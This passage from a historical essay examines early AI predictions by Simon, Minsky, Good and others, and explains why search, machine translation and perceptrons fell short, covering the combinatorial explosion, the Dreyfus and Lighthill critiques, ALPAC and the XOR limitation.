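By one reading, the music prediction had nearly come true before Simon made it. He told his audience that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was composing music using what he believed was the counterpoint of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina, and that "a competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting. To meet the prediction, "critics", rather than one judge, had to find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music. Simon did not say how many critics, or whether they should know that a computer had written the piece. It's unclear how much credit belongs to the people who programmed the rules of counterpoint. Sullivan could not name a candidate and asked his readers for one. More than twenty years later, Acquisition Talk described computers as writing music that nobody seemed to listen to. Neither could settle the matter, because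 the prediction doesn't include a test.

The psychology prediction is even vaguer, and people sometimes quote it in a shortened form that could hardly turn out false. Conversable Economist ends the quotation at "or of qualitative statements", and psychologists had always written theories as qualitative statements. Sullivan gives the full version, in which the statements must be about the characteristics of computer programs.

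In that form, the prediction clearly missed its date. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller supported the new approach, that as late as 1969 the Center had run no simulations of thought on its computer. In 1965–66 the computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even at his own university, Carnegie Mellon, most of the younger psychologists he and his colleagues tried to recruit "did not become believers". Since programs had not taken over at Harvard or Carnegie Mellon by 1967, they had hardly done so in the rest of psychology.

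Later developments are harder to judge. Psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, this happened mostly after personal computers arrived in psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. A theory that describes memory as storage and retrieval owes something to computers, but whether it is a statement about computer programs is debatable. Judging whether "most" theories qualify would also require deciding what counts as a separate theory.

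### Simon's own verdict

Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. In an interview in *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983), he said he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. Fifteen years later William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, emailed him asking for the source of the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons, and added in brackets that some people never seem to learn.

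The email doesn't explain what made them successful. Berliner recalled that Simon defended such predictions in conversation by saying they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals". This defence has some merit. Simon recruited students to work on chess, Berliner among them, and Carnegie Mellon became an important centre of computer chess. But a prediction can motivate people and still be completely wrong, and Simon told the managers and mathematicians in Pittsburgh that he was basing his predictions on the state of research, rather than presenting them as goals.

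### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known prediction about AI, that machines would match people at every kind of work by 1980, comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Many writers date it to 1965, which would move the deadline to 1985.

The sentence is part of an argument about jobs. Simon was applying the doctrine of comparative advantage, which says that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if the other party is better at everything. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in handling rough, irregular surroundings, as in driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that depend on meeting people face to face. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organization's day-to-day work and more maintenance of the system that did it.

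Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all, but it only partly supports that reading. Economists use comparative advantage to explain who will do a job, and people would still have some comparative advantage even if machines could do every job. Simon himself separated what machines could do from what they would do, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". The passage does show that he did not expect machines to be good value at everything. A machine that could drive a digger at ten times the cost of a human driver would satisfy his technological claim, but it would be much less impressive than the quotation alone suggests.

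The forecast failed even on this weaker reading. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Daniel Crevier, who wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s".

### Minsky in 1961, 1967 and 1970

Minsky's views are harder to establish than Simon's, because the most famous quotation attributed to him may not be his. In 1961 he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" and that he believed Simon's group agreed. He died in 2016, but the outcome can't refute his statement because he wrote only that this "may" happen.

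Minsky was more definite in 1967, when he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have come true between 1992 and 1997. In August 1997, Simon and Munakata, who had every reason to be generous to the field, wrote that computers were "still far behind people in performing in complex everyday environments". Minsky's prediction therefore counts as a miss.

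In a 1970 article for Life magazine, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level within months. According to Crevier, Minsky vehemently denied having said this as soon as he saw it in print, and sent out a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck also reports a long rebuttal in her history of the field. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

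Other people in the article also complained. Bert Raphael had spent a lot of time with Darrach, who was writing about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Raphael told McCorduck that the researchers had been switching computers throughout the visit and had never demonstrated anything, but Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

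Besides the wrong first name for Turing, Muehlhauser found other errors that can be checked without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout. He also claimed that the robot, with the right equipment, could spend months on the moon without instructions from Earth, gathering rocks and laying bridges over crevices. Crevier commented that Shakey could "barely negotiate straight corridors".

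Minsky's own account is also hard to confirm. He remembered sharing the "realism" of McCarthy, who used to say that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away. But Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that line back only to 1981, and a similar remark by McCarthy only to 1977. He also hadn't seen a copy of the rebuttal. So it isn't clear what Minsky expected in 1970, and he may well have said something optimistic to a reporter. But a careless reporter's version of a conversation, which the speaker promptly disowned, is poor evidence for an exact range of years. Minsky's 1967 writing is better evidence that he was overconfident.

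### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good, the British mathematician whose guess of 1978 appears in the table above, returned to the subject several times. Muehlhauser collected four of his statements. Where Good gave a number of years, the last column shows the calculated dates.

| Published | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", which could then help to design a better one | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½: 1972 to 1989 |
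| 1962 | A machine that designs its own successor and sets off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probably than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years: 1984 to 2004 |

Good based his reasoning for the 1962 date on evolution, which had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, with only the last million or so in human form. He inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design. Good put the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

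The argument depends on engineering difficulty being proportional to the time evolution took. Good gave no method for building the lizard, so he had little basis for his date.

In 1959 Good expected the machine in about 20 years, in 1962 in 16 years, and in 1970 in 24 years. The expected wait had grown slightly over eleven years, although the later machine was also more ambitious. Every date in the table has passed, but Good did revise his estimates publicly and gave a margin for most of them. His 1959 range also applied only if the machine was built within a century, which he thought only more likely than not.

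### How widely researchers shared the optimism

Mitchell treats forecasts like these as part of a pattern of overconfidence that recurs throughout the history of AI. Muehlhauser agrees that the optimism was real and places its peak between 1956 and 1973, but he thinks people often exaggerate it. Most early publications on AI did not mention how soon human-level machines would arrive. He suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, in which case the surviving forecasts come from an unusually hopeful group.

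Some prominent people were more cautious. In a panel discussion in 1961, Claude Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, explained why a computer's ability to imitate any other machine did not mean it could imitate the brain in practice. Somebody first has to describe the other machine exactly, which nobody could do for the brain, and the imitation usually runs much more slowly than the original. He suspected that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. That description fits modern neural networks fairly well, although they run on digital chips. Two years later he wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

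Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon did not consider human-level AI plausible within a few decades. But Mitchell quotes Shannon's 1961 forecast of something close to science-fiction robots by 1976 at the latest. He was evidently much more cautious about general intelligence than about robots, so he can look like a sceptic or an enthusiast depending on which statement is quoted.

At the same panel, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who began by saying he was no expert on computers, argued with McCarthy and Minsky. McCarthy told him his picture of the field was "almost completely false". Minsky said the IBM 704 might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had a larger memory, though he doubted it. (A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.) When Minsky also bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person,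 Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider based a research programme on the assumption that machines would not replace people soon. In his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he observed that some of the largest computer systems kept human operators mainly for functions that it had "proved infeasible to automate". He proposed that people should set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop his partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", which meant that machines might stop needing people anywhere from 1975 to 2465. That range was too wide to give a useful date, but it reflected what researchers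 knew much better than a precise forecast would have.

Individual statements can't show what the field as a whole believed. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They said when they expected computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level:

| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
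|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The median answer falls between 1992 and 2022, so the typical respondent was far less hopeful than Simon had been in 1960. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Darrach's report, two years earlier, that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers. Still, more than a quarter wrongly expected human-level machines by 1992. The group that chose 20 to 50 years did little better. Sarma and colleagues describe a comparison with a well-educated adult in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored only 27 out of 100.

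The survey supports Muehlhauser's view that the famous forecasts were not typical, at least for 1972. But some of the early confidence had gone by then. In 1966 an official committee had reported that no machine translation of general scientific text was in prospect, and the American government had cancelled its funding for such projects. Had the same 67 people been surveyed in 1960, they might have given much earlier dates. The survey also doesn't count against Mitchell's criticism of the leading figures, because it didn't measure how confident respondents were. Minsky had said he was convinced, but a researcher who ticked "20 years or less" may have been guessing.

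## Why success on small problems did not carry over

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would let computers prove an important theorem and compose good music. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the passage in an early attack on the field, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The extrapolation failed mainly because the number of sequences a program has to search grows much faster than the length of the solution, and because small problems leave out most of the knowledge that larger ones need.

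### How fast a search grows

Suppose a program can take any of b steps from each position, where b is called the branching factor. There are b possible sequences of one step. Each can continue in b ways, so there are b × b sequences of two steps and b^d sequences of d steps. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. In the table, each move by either player adds one to the depth, so a depth of ten means five moves by each side.

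| Depth | Sequences | Time at a million sequences a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 million million | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 thousand million million | 87 years |

Faster machines help little. A machine 1,000 times faster can search x moves deeper in the same time, where 35^x = 1,000. So x = ln(1,000)/ln(35), which is about 1.9, or roughly one more move by each player. A machine a trillion times faster would search fewer than eight moves deeper, counting both players' moves.

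McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, his reply to a critical 1973 British report, that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. They overestimated how much these heuristics could limit the explosion.

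### What pruning saves

Alpha-beta pruning cuts down a search without affecting the quality of play. Suppose a chess program has found that move A keeps the game level and is now considering move B. If the first reply it tries wins a rook for the opponent, B is already worse than A, and the program can skip the other 34 replies. A program that always tries the best move first has to examine only about 2 × b^(d/2) sequences. At depth ten in chess, that is about 105 million, which would take under two minutes instead of 87 years.

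Alpha-beta pruning can cut the effective branching factor in chess from 35 to its square root, about 5.9, so a thousandfold increase in speed lets a program search four moves deeper instead of two. The search still grows exponentially, and at depth 20 the pruned search is twice as large as the full search at depth ten. Pruning saves nothing if the program tries the worst moves first, so it works best when the program can already estimate fairly well which moves are good.

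The other way is to discard moves that merely look unpromising. Keeping five moves out of 35 at every point leaves fewer than ten million sequences at depth ten, but a program that discards every move that loses a queen will never find a winning queen sacrifice. In 1955 Newell suggested that the machine should occasionally look for such sacrifices at random. Dreyfus objected that it should look when a sacrifice is relevant, and that nobody had found heuristics for recognizing when that was. McCarthy reported that chess programs' mistakes usually came from failing to examine a line of play, rather than from misjudging the final position.

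Some early successes came from problems where the combinatorial explosion was mild. In draughts, captures are compulsory and pieces block each other, so a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead. Arthur Samuel's draughts program beat a former champion of Connecticut. In logic, Hao Wang's program took under five minutes, without heuristics, to prove all 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen for the Logic Theorist. Dreyfus was right to think this significant, because it showed that the theorems that had made heuristic search look powerful were easy enough for a systematic method designed for that branch of logic.

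### The complexity results of 1971 and 1972

In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook studied a problem called satisfiability. The input is a formula built from variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Checking one choice is quick, but 50 variables allow about a million billion choices. Cook proved that a method that was fast on every such formula would lead to fast methods for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem, such as its square or cube. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that a fast method for any one of 21 well-known problems, including some in scheduling and packing, would give fast methods for all of them.

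These results apply to the Logic Theorist's subject. A formula in its logic is a theorem exactly when no assignment of true and false to its variables makes its negation true. So unless fast methods exist for the whole family of problems, every general method for proving these theorems, including Wang's, will become too slow to use on some of them. Before these results, researchers could hope that a cleverer program would remove the explosion.

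Most computer scientists suspect that fast methods are impossible, but Cook and Karp did not prove it. Their results also concern the worst case, and a method that fails on some formulas may be quick on nearly all the ones people care about. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables. The results cannot explain why people could do things that programs could not, because a brain has no known way around the same limits.

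### What small problems leave out

The General Problem Solver (GPS) solved a river-crossing puzzle using a description that could not represent a leaking boat or a bridge upstream, so the program did not have to rule out either possibility.

Dreyfus used betting on horses to show what happens without such a description. A program could do fairly well from each horse's age, jockey and past results, perhaps better than an average tipster. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. The program would never finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it ignores most of them, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. A programmer can in principle list everything relevant to a chess game, but in ordinary life the list has no end.

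This is a real difficulty, but Dreyfus made the choice sound starker than it is. Human gamblers also fail to consider things like goldenrod, and they lose money when those things matter. A program only has to estimate what is likely to matter, though nobody in 1965 knew how to write one that could make those estimates across everyday life.

McCarthy gave a similar example from aviation. Conventional engineering could land an aircraft automatically on a straight runway, because radio signals gave its exact position and someone guaranteed that nothing was in the way. On an unprepared dirt strip, the system would first have to tell the strip from a road, then watch for cows, potholes and mud. He thought that representing this kind of knowledge in a program was one of the field's main unsolved problems.

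The second obstacle makes the first one worse, because each fact a programmer adds gives the search something else to try. The Logic Theorist had already slowed down on some theorems when it had more theorems stored in memory.

### Dreyfus's critique

Dreyfus found a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation, but he wrote that pattern recognition had never had simple early successes. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. That year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen. Another scientist praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but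 Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

He blamed the difficulties on three human abilities that he believed programs lacked.

One human ability Dreyfus pointed to was using information at the edge of attention. A chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud first noticed an undefended rook, and only then started calculating. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn.

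Hubert Dreyfus also argued that programs could not tell what is essential from what is not. When GPS planned a proof in logic, it ignored minor details, but only because its designers had already sorted the twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones. This is probably his best-supported point, since the designers described the sorting themselves.

People can also leave a term ambiguous. A chess player defines "danger" only as precisely as the position requires, while early programs needed a definition in advance.

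In the report's most famous passage, Dreyfus disputes a definition of progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology on AI, had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Mitchell quotes a later version in which the climber is a monkey and Dreyfus credits the comparison to his brother Stuart, an engineer. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, named this error the first-step fallacy.

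The comparison is persuasive partly because trees obviously don't reach the moon, but in 1965 nobody knew how far heuristic search would go. To show that a success is a false first step, a critic has to explain why the method won't extend to larger problems. For search, one reason is the combinatorial explosion. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, described researchers trying to take the next step and discovering the "prohibitive economics" of the explosion.

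Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's predictions were less accurate. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, and that computers were near the limit of what they could do. He also held that no program for a digital computer could use natural language or recognize varied or distorted patterns. Computers now do both, and no human player can match the best chess programs.

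Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that "digital computer" in Dreyfus's report often means a computer programmed with the methods of the time. That excuses some sentences, but Dreyfus also concluded that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines until non-digital computers existed. He took this idea from Shannon's 1961 remarks about a new type of computer. Dreyfus was roughly right about how the knowledge would have to be organized but wrong about the hardware, since neural networks fit Shannon's remarks but run on digital chips.

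In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could work. That is a fair objection to Dreyfus's predictions, but it has less force against the evidence that existing programs had stalled.

### Lighthill's diagnosis

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more grant applications in AI and wanted an outsider's opinion of the field before deciding on them. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) said he had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into advanced automation (A), computer models of the brain and nervous system (C), and a "bridge" between them, mainly building robots (B). He accepted the aims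 of A and C, despite many disappointments, but doubted there were good reasons to do B at all.

According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill argued that, because of the combinatorial explosion, general methods soon took impractically long and needed detailed heuristics for each problem. Chess programs, for example, had reached only the level of human amateurs.

McCarthy did not dispute most of these facts, but he objected that Lighthill's categories left no room for AI's main scientific aim, studying how information and problem solving are structured, whether in a machine or a brain. He also criticized his own field, writing that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. He named GPS as one of the general schemes whose inventors had misjudged them and so published predictions that failed. He still expected one of these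 schemes to succeed eventually, but asked inventors to state their hopes more cautiously.

Lighthill expected category B to disappear within 25 years, but researchers were still building robots of this kind in 1998. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that chess programs would rise above the "experienced amateur" level by 1978. He thought master-level play would probably need a program that could recognize general patterns on the board, and said he did not see how anyone could set a date for that.

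### McDermott's warning and Mitchell's fallacies

Drew McDermott's "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976) criticized habits of his own field, including naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hoped they would have. If a researcher calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", readers may believe that it understands, and so may the researcher. McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. The name "General Problem Solver" would fail this test, since a reader who knew the program only by a code number would have to judge it by the puzzles it had solved. According to Ireson-Paine, in a piece of the same title, McDermott also mocked researchers who treat listing a program's faults as equal to fixing them, and admitted to making the same mistakes himself.

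Mitchell included this "wishful mnemonic" among four fallacies that she thinks lead to overconfident predictions:

1. People treat success in a narrow area as a step along a continuous road to general intelligence. IBM, for example, described its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing.
2. People expect machines to find the same things easy or hard as they do. In fact, programmers have found chess easier to automate than walking down a crowded pavement.
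3. People give programs and tests wishful names. A program can beat humans on a test of "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.
4. People assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that enough computing power with the right software could reproduce it without a body or emotions.

The first and third are errors in reasoning from evidence, however well AI does later. The second described the twentieth-century record well, but in 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and language models have since become good at it. The fourth is the weakest, because her evidence comes from studies of people and suggests that human thought depends on the body, which does not show that every kind of intelligence must.

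### Was search a mistake, or too early?

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards for good results), came close to concluding that search was the right idea, despite its failures in the 1960s. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He argued that knowledge people write in by hand helps at first but later holds a program back. In *A Better Lesson*, published in March 2019, Brooks summarized Sutton's argument as saying that, over 70 years, more computation and less built-in knowledge had always won.

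Chess fits this argument fairly well, since Deep Blue relied heavily on speed, though it also contained a good deal of hand-written chess knowledge. Go fits it better. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so there are nearly four billion sequences of only four moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, used neural networks to narrow its search. One network suggested a few promising moves, which reduced b, and another estimated who was winning, which reduced d by letting the program stop early. A version published in 2017 learned entirely by playing against itself. McCarthy had written that a successful Go program would certainly need to divide a position into smaller problems and combine the answers. AlphaGo's designers did not program that in, although its networks may have learned something similar.

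Today's reasoning models, a looser case, are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train many of them by rewarding correct final answers. The steps may include trying an approach, finding a mistake and going back, and the models often do better on hard problems when given more computing time. Some systems also produce many answers and use a separate program to pick one that passes a test. This resembles the "generate and test" of the 1950s, except that training now guides which step to try. The approach works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, but there is still no such test for Simon's example of an executive drafting a sick-leave policy.

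The early researchers were right that intelligent programs would need selective search, but they were too early because their machines were far too slow to train large networks. Faster machines alone would not have been enough, as the arithmetic for chess shows. The researchers also expected people to write the rules of thumb and choose the representation, and this did not scale. Sutton's argument doesn't support their predicted dates either, since it is about which methods win in the long run, not how long that takes.

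### Whether learning has a limit of its own

In November 2026, Brooks warned in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* that neural networks and reinforcement learning, after many successes, could also stop producing new ones, and that nobody knows when. His main example is steam power. People first used it at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. Later improvements took it into factories, locomotives and ocean-going ships, and in 1884 the steam turbine made it a source of electricity. Around 1900, new uses stopped appearing. Petrol engines beat steam in cars, and it did not suit aircraft. Since new technologies take decades to become practical, Brooks wants researchers to start work now on successors to today's learning methods.

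That is sensible advice about research but a weak forecast. Brooks gives no date, so no result can prove him wrong, although he is open about not knowing. He doesn't identify anything in learning that corresponds to b^d, a reason why the next step should take so much more work than the last. His example of steam also allows for a very long period of success, because people kept finding new uses for it for nearly two centuries and steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity.

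People who expect learning to continue reply that measurements of AI capability up to autumn 2026 show no such limit. These measurements are better evidence than analogy, and they count against the claim that the methods have already stalled, but they can't rule out a limit further on. Learning also has diminishing returns, since each further improvement in a language model's ability to predict text has tended to require multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount. And a rising score is evidence mainly about the kind of task being measured, as with chess programs, which improved for decades without becoming any better at drafting documents.

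## The same promise for learning, translation and expert systems

Early successes in machine translation, neural networks, expert systems and the deep learning of the 2010s led researchers to promise too much, as early successes in search programs had. Some of these promises came true much later.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed the sentences in Roman letters, and the machine printed the English almost at once. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, six rules and a little over 60 sentences. Most of the sentences were about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes", but the reporters preferred the 20 or so on other subjects.

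The rules worked by matching code numbers. The Russian stem "ugl-" can belong to the word for "angle" or the word for "coal". The dictionary listed both English words, with a code that made the program check the next item. The code for the ending "-a" selected "angle", and the code for "-ya" selected "coal". The program could check only neighbouring items, choose between at most two translations and swap two adjacent items. It had no categories for nouns or verbs. Its designers avoided negatives, questions and subordinate clauses.

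Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, reportedly forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages. One newspaper reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, a front-page New York Times article, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. He also wrote that IBM would now design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. Both three-to-five-year forecasts were therefore due between 1957 and 1959.

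Georgetown did not get a grant for a full-scale project until June 1956. More than twenty researchers joined it, studied the 1954 codes for a few months, and then abandoned them. When the project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output. The corrected versions took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translation.

In October 1963 three government agencies that had funded machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, first met in April 1964. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), includes samples from four systems that had translated the same article on space biology. One listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word can mean either and the program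 printed both. Another translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". In a test with physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

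ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences and noted that they were more readable than the output of ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program had to handle only sentences chosen for it, while the later systems worked on unprepared text. This is a fair criticism of the comparison as a measure of progress, and it also explains why the 1954 demonstration was poor evidence for Dostert's forecast. The program did produce the translations, but for the sentences outside chemistry, its designers had written dictionary entries and codes specially for the occasion, so adding more words would not have extended the method to other text.

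Some American machine translation projects had already ended by then and others carried on, although some histories say that the government cancelled all its funding at this point. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in Science, listed the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects. Hutchins nevertheless holds that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. The committee's reasons were partly economic. It had found about 500 translators looking for work through the public employment service in Washington, and no requests for a full-time translator.

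Machine translation eventually worked. In 2006 Google launched a free service that learned from large collections of human-translated documents, and in 2016 it began moving the service to neural networks. Anyone can now get a usable translation of a Russian scientific article in seconds. Dostert's forecast came true about half a century late, without using any of his team's rules. Victor Yngve of MIT made the most accurate forecast. He told Pierce that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, but that it was "anybody's guess how soon".

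### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron to learn to sort images into classes. Light sensors feed a layer of association units through random connections, and these units feed one or more response units. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses would correctly identify a new square or circle 85 per cent of the time after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 had confirmed the main predictions of his theory. The machine had not yet been built, but he expected a working model within a year.

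In the 1958 design, an association unit gained strength whenever it was active. Textbooks now usually teach a later rule, which changes the connections only after a mistake. A simple perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds an adjustable constant, b. It answers 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and otherwise it answers 0.

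Suppose that w₁ = 1, w₂ = −2 and b = 0, that both inputs are 1, and that the correct answer is 1.

1. The sum is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1, so the perceptron wrongly answers 0.
2. Because the answer was too low, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. The new values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 1.
3. The sum is now 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the perceptron correctly answers 1.

If it had wrongly answered 1, the rule would have subtracted these amounts instead. A correction for one example can make the answer to another wrong, so training goes through the examples repeatedly. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* explains that if any weights classify every training example correctly, the rule is mathematically guaranteed to find such weights in a finite number of steps.

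The most extravagant promise came from the US Navy, which was funding the perceptron. According to a 1958 New York Times story quoted in The Conversation, the Navy expected it to lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later, the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

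Rosenblatt was more careful, but he still made large claims. He introduced the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". He wrote that it could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that a later version might translate speech, or travel on a spacecraft and describe what it found. But he added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that practical applications were not close, and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years". He gave a firm date only for the working model, which his group demonstrated in 1960, about a year late. Neither he nor the Navy set a deadline for the larger claims, but by 1968, ten years after his article, no perceptron could translate speech or explore a planet.

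In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could and could not compute. The standard illustration of their argument is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To compute it, the two-input perceptron above would have to meet four conditions.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
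| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so it is also greater than 0. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all four, and training cannot find any that do.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output removes the problem. If that unit comes on only when both inputs are 1, the output can add the two inputs and subtract twice the value of the extra unit. Rosenblatt's machine had units in the middle, but their incoming connections were random and training did not change them. Minsky and Papert also showed that some problems stay hard even with such units. For example, to tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd, a perceptron needs at least one unit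 connected to every point. Networks that could learn useful middle units might have avoided these limits, but nobody then had a good general way to train them.

Many people took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for the subject "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Papert (1988) later wrote that he and Minsky had shown only that networks with one layer of adjustable connections have serious limitations.

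In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. In the 2010s such networks "exceeded expectations in one application after another", according to Communications of the ACM. Computers now read handwriting, respond to speech and translate it. Much of what Rosenblatt imagined has therefore come true, roughly fifty years after he described it, but there is no evidence researchers agree on that the Navy's claim about consciousness has come true.

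### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

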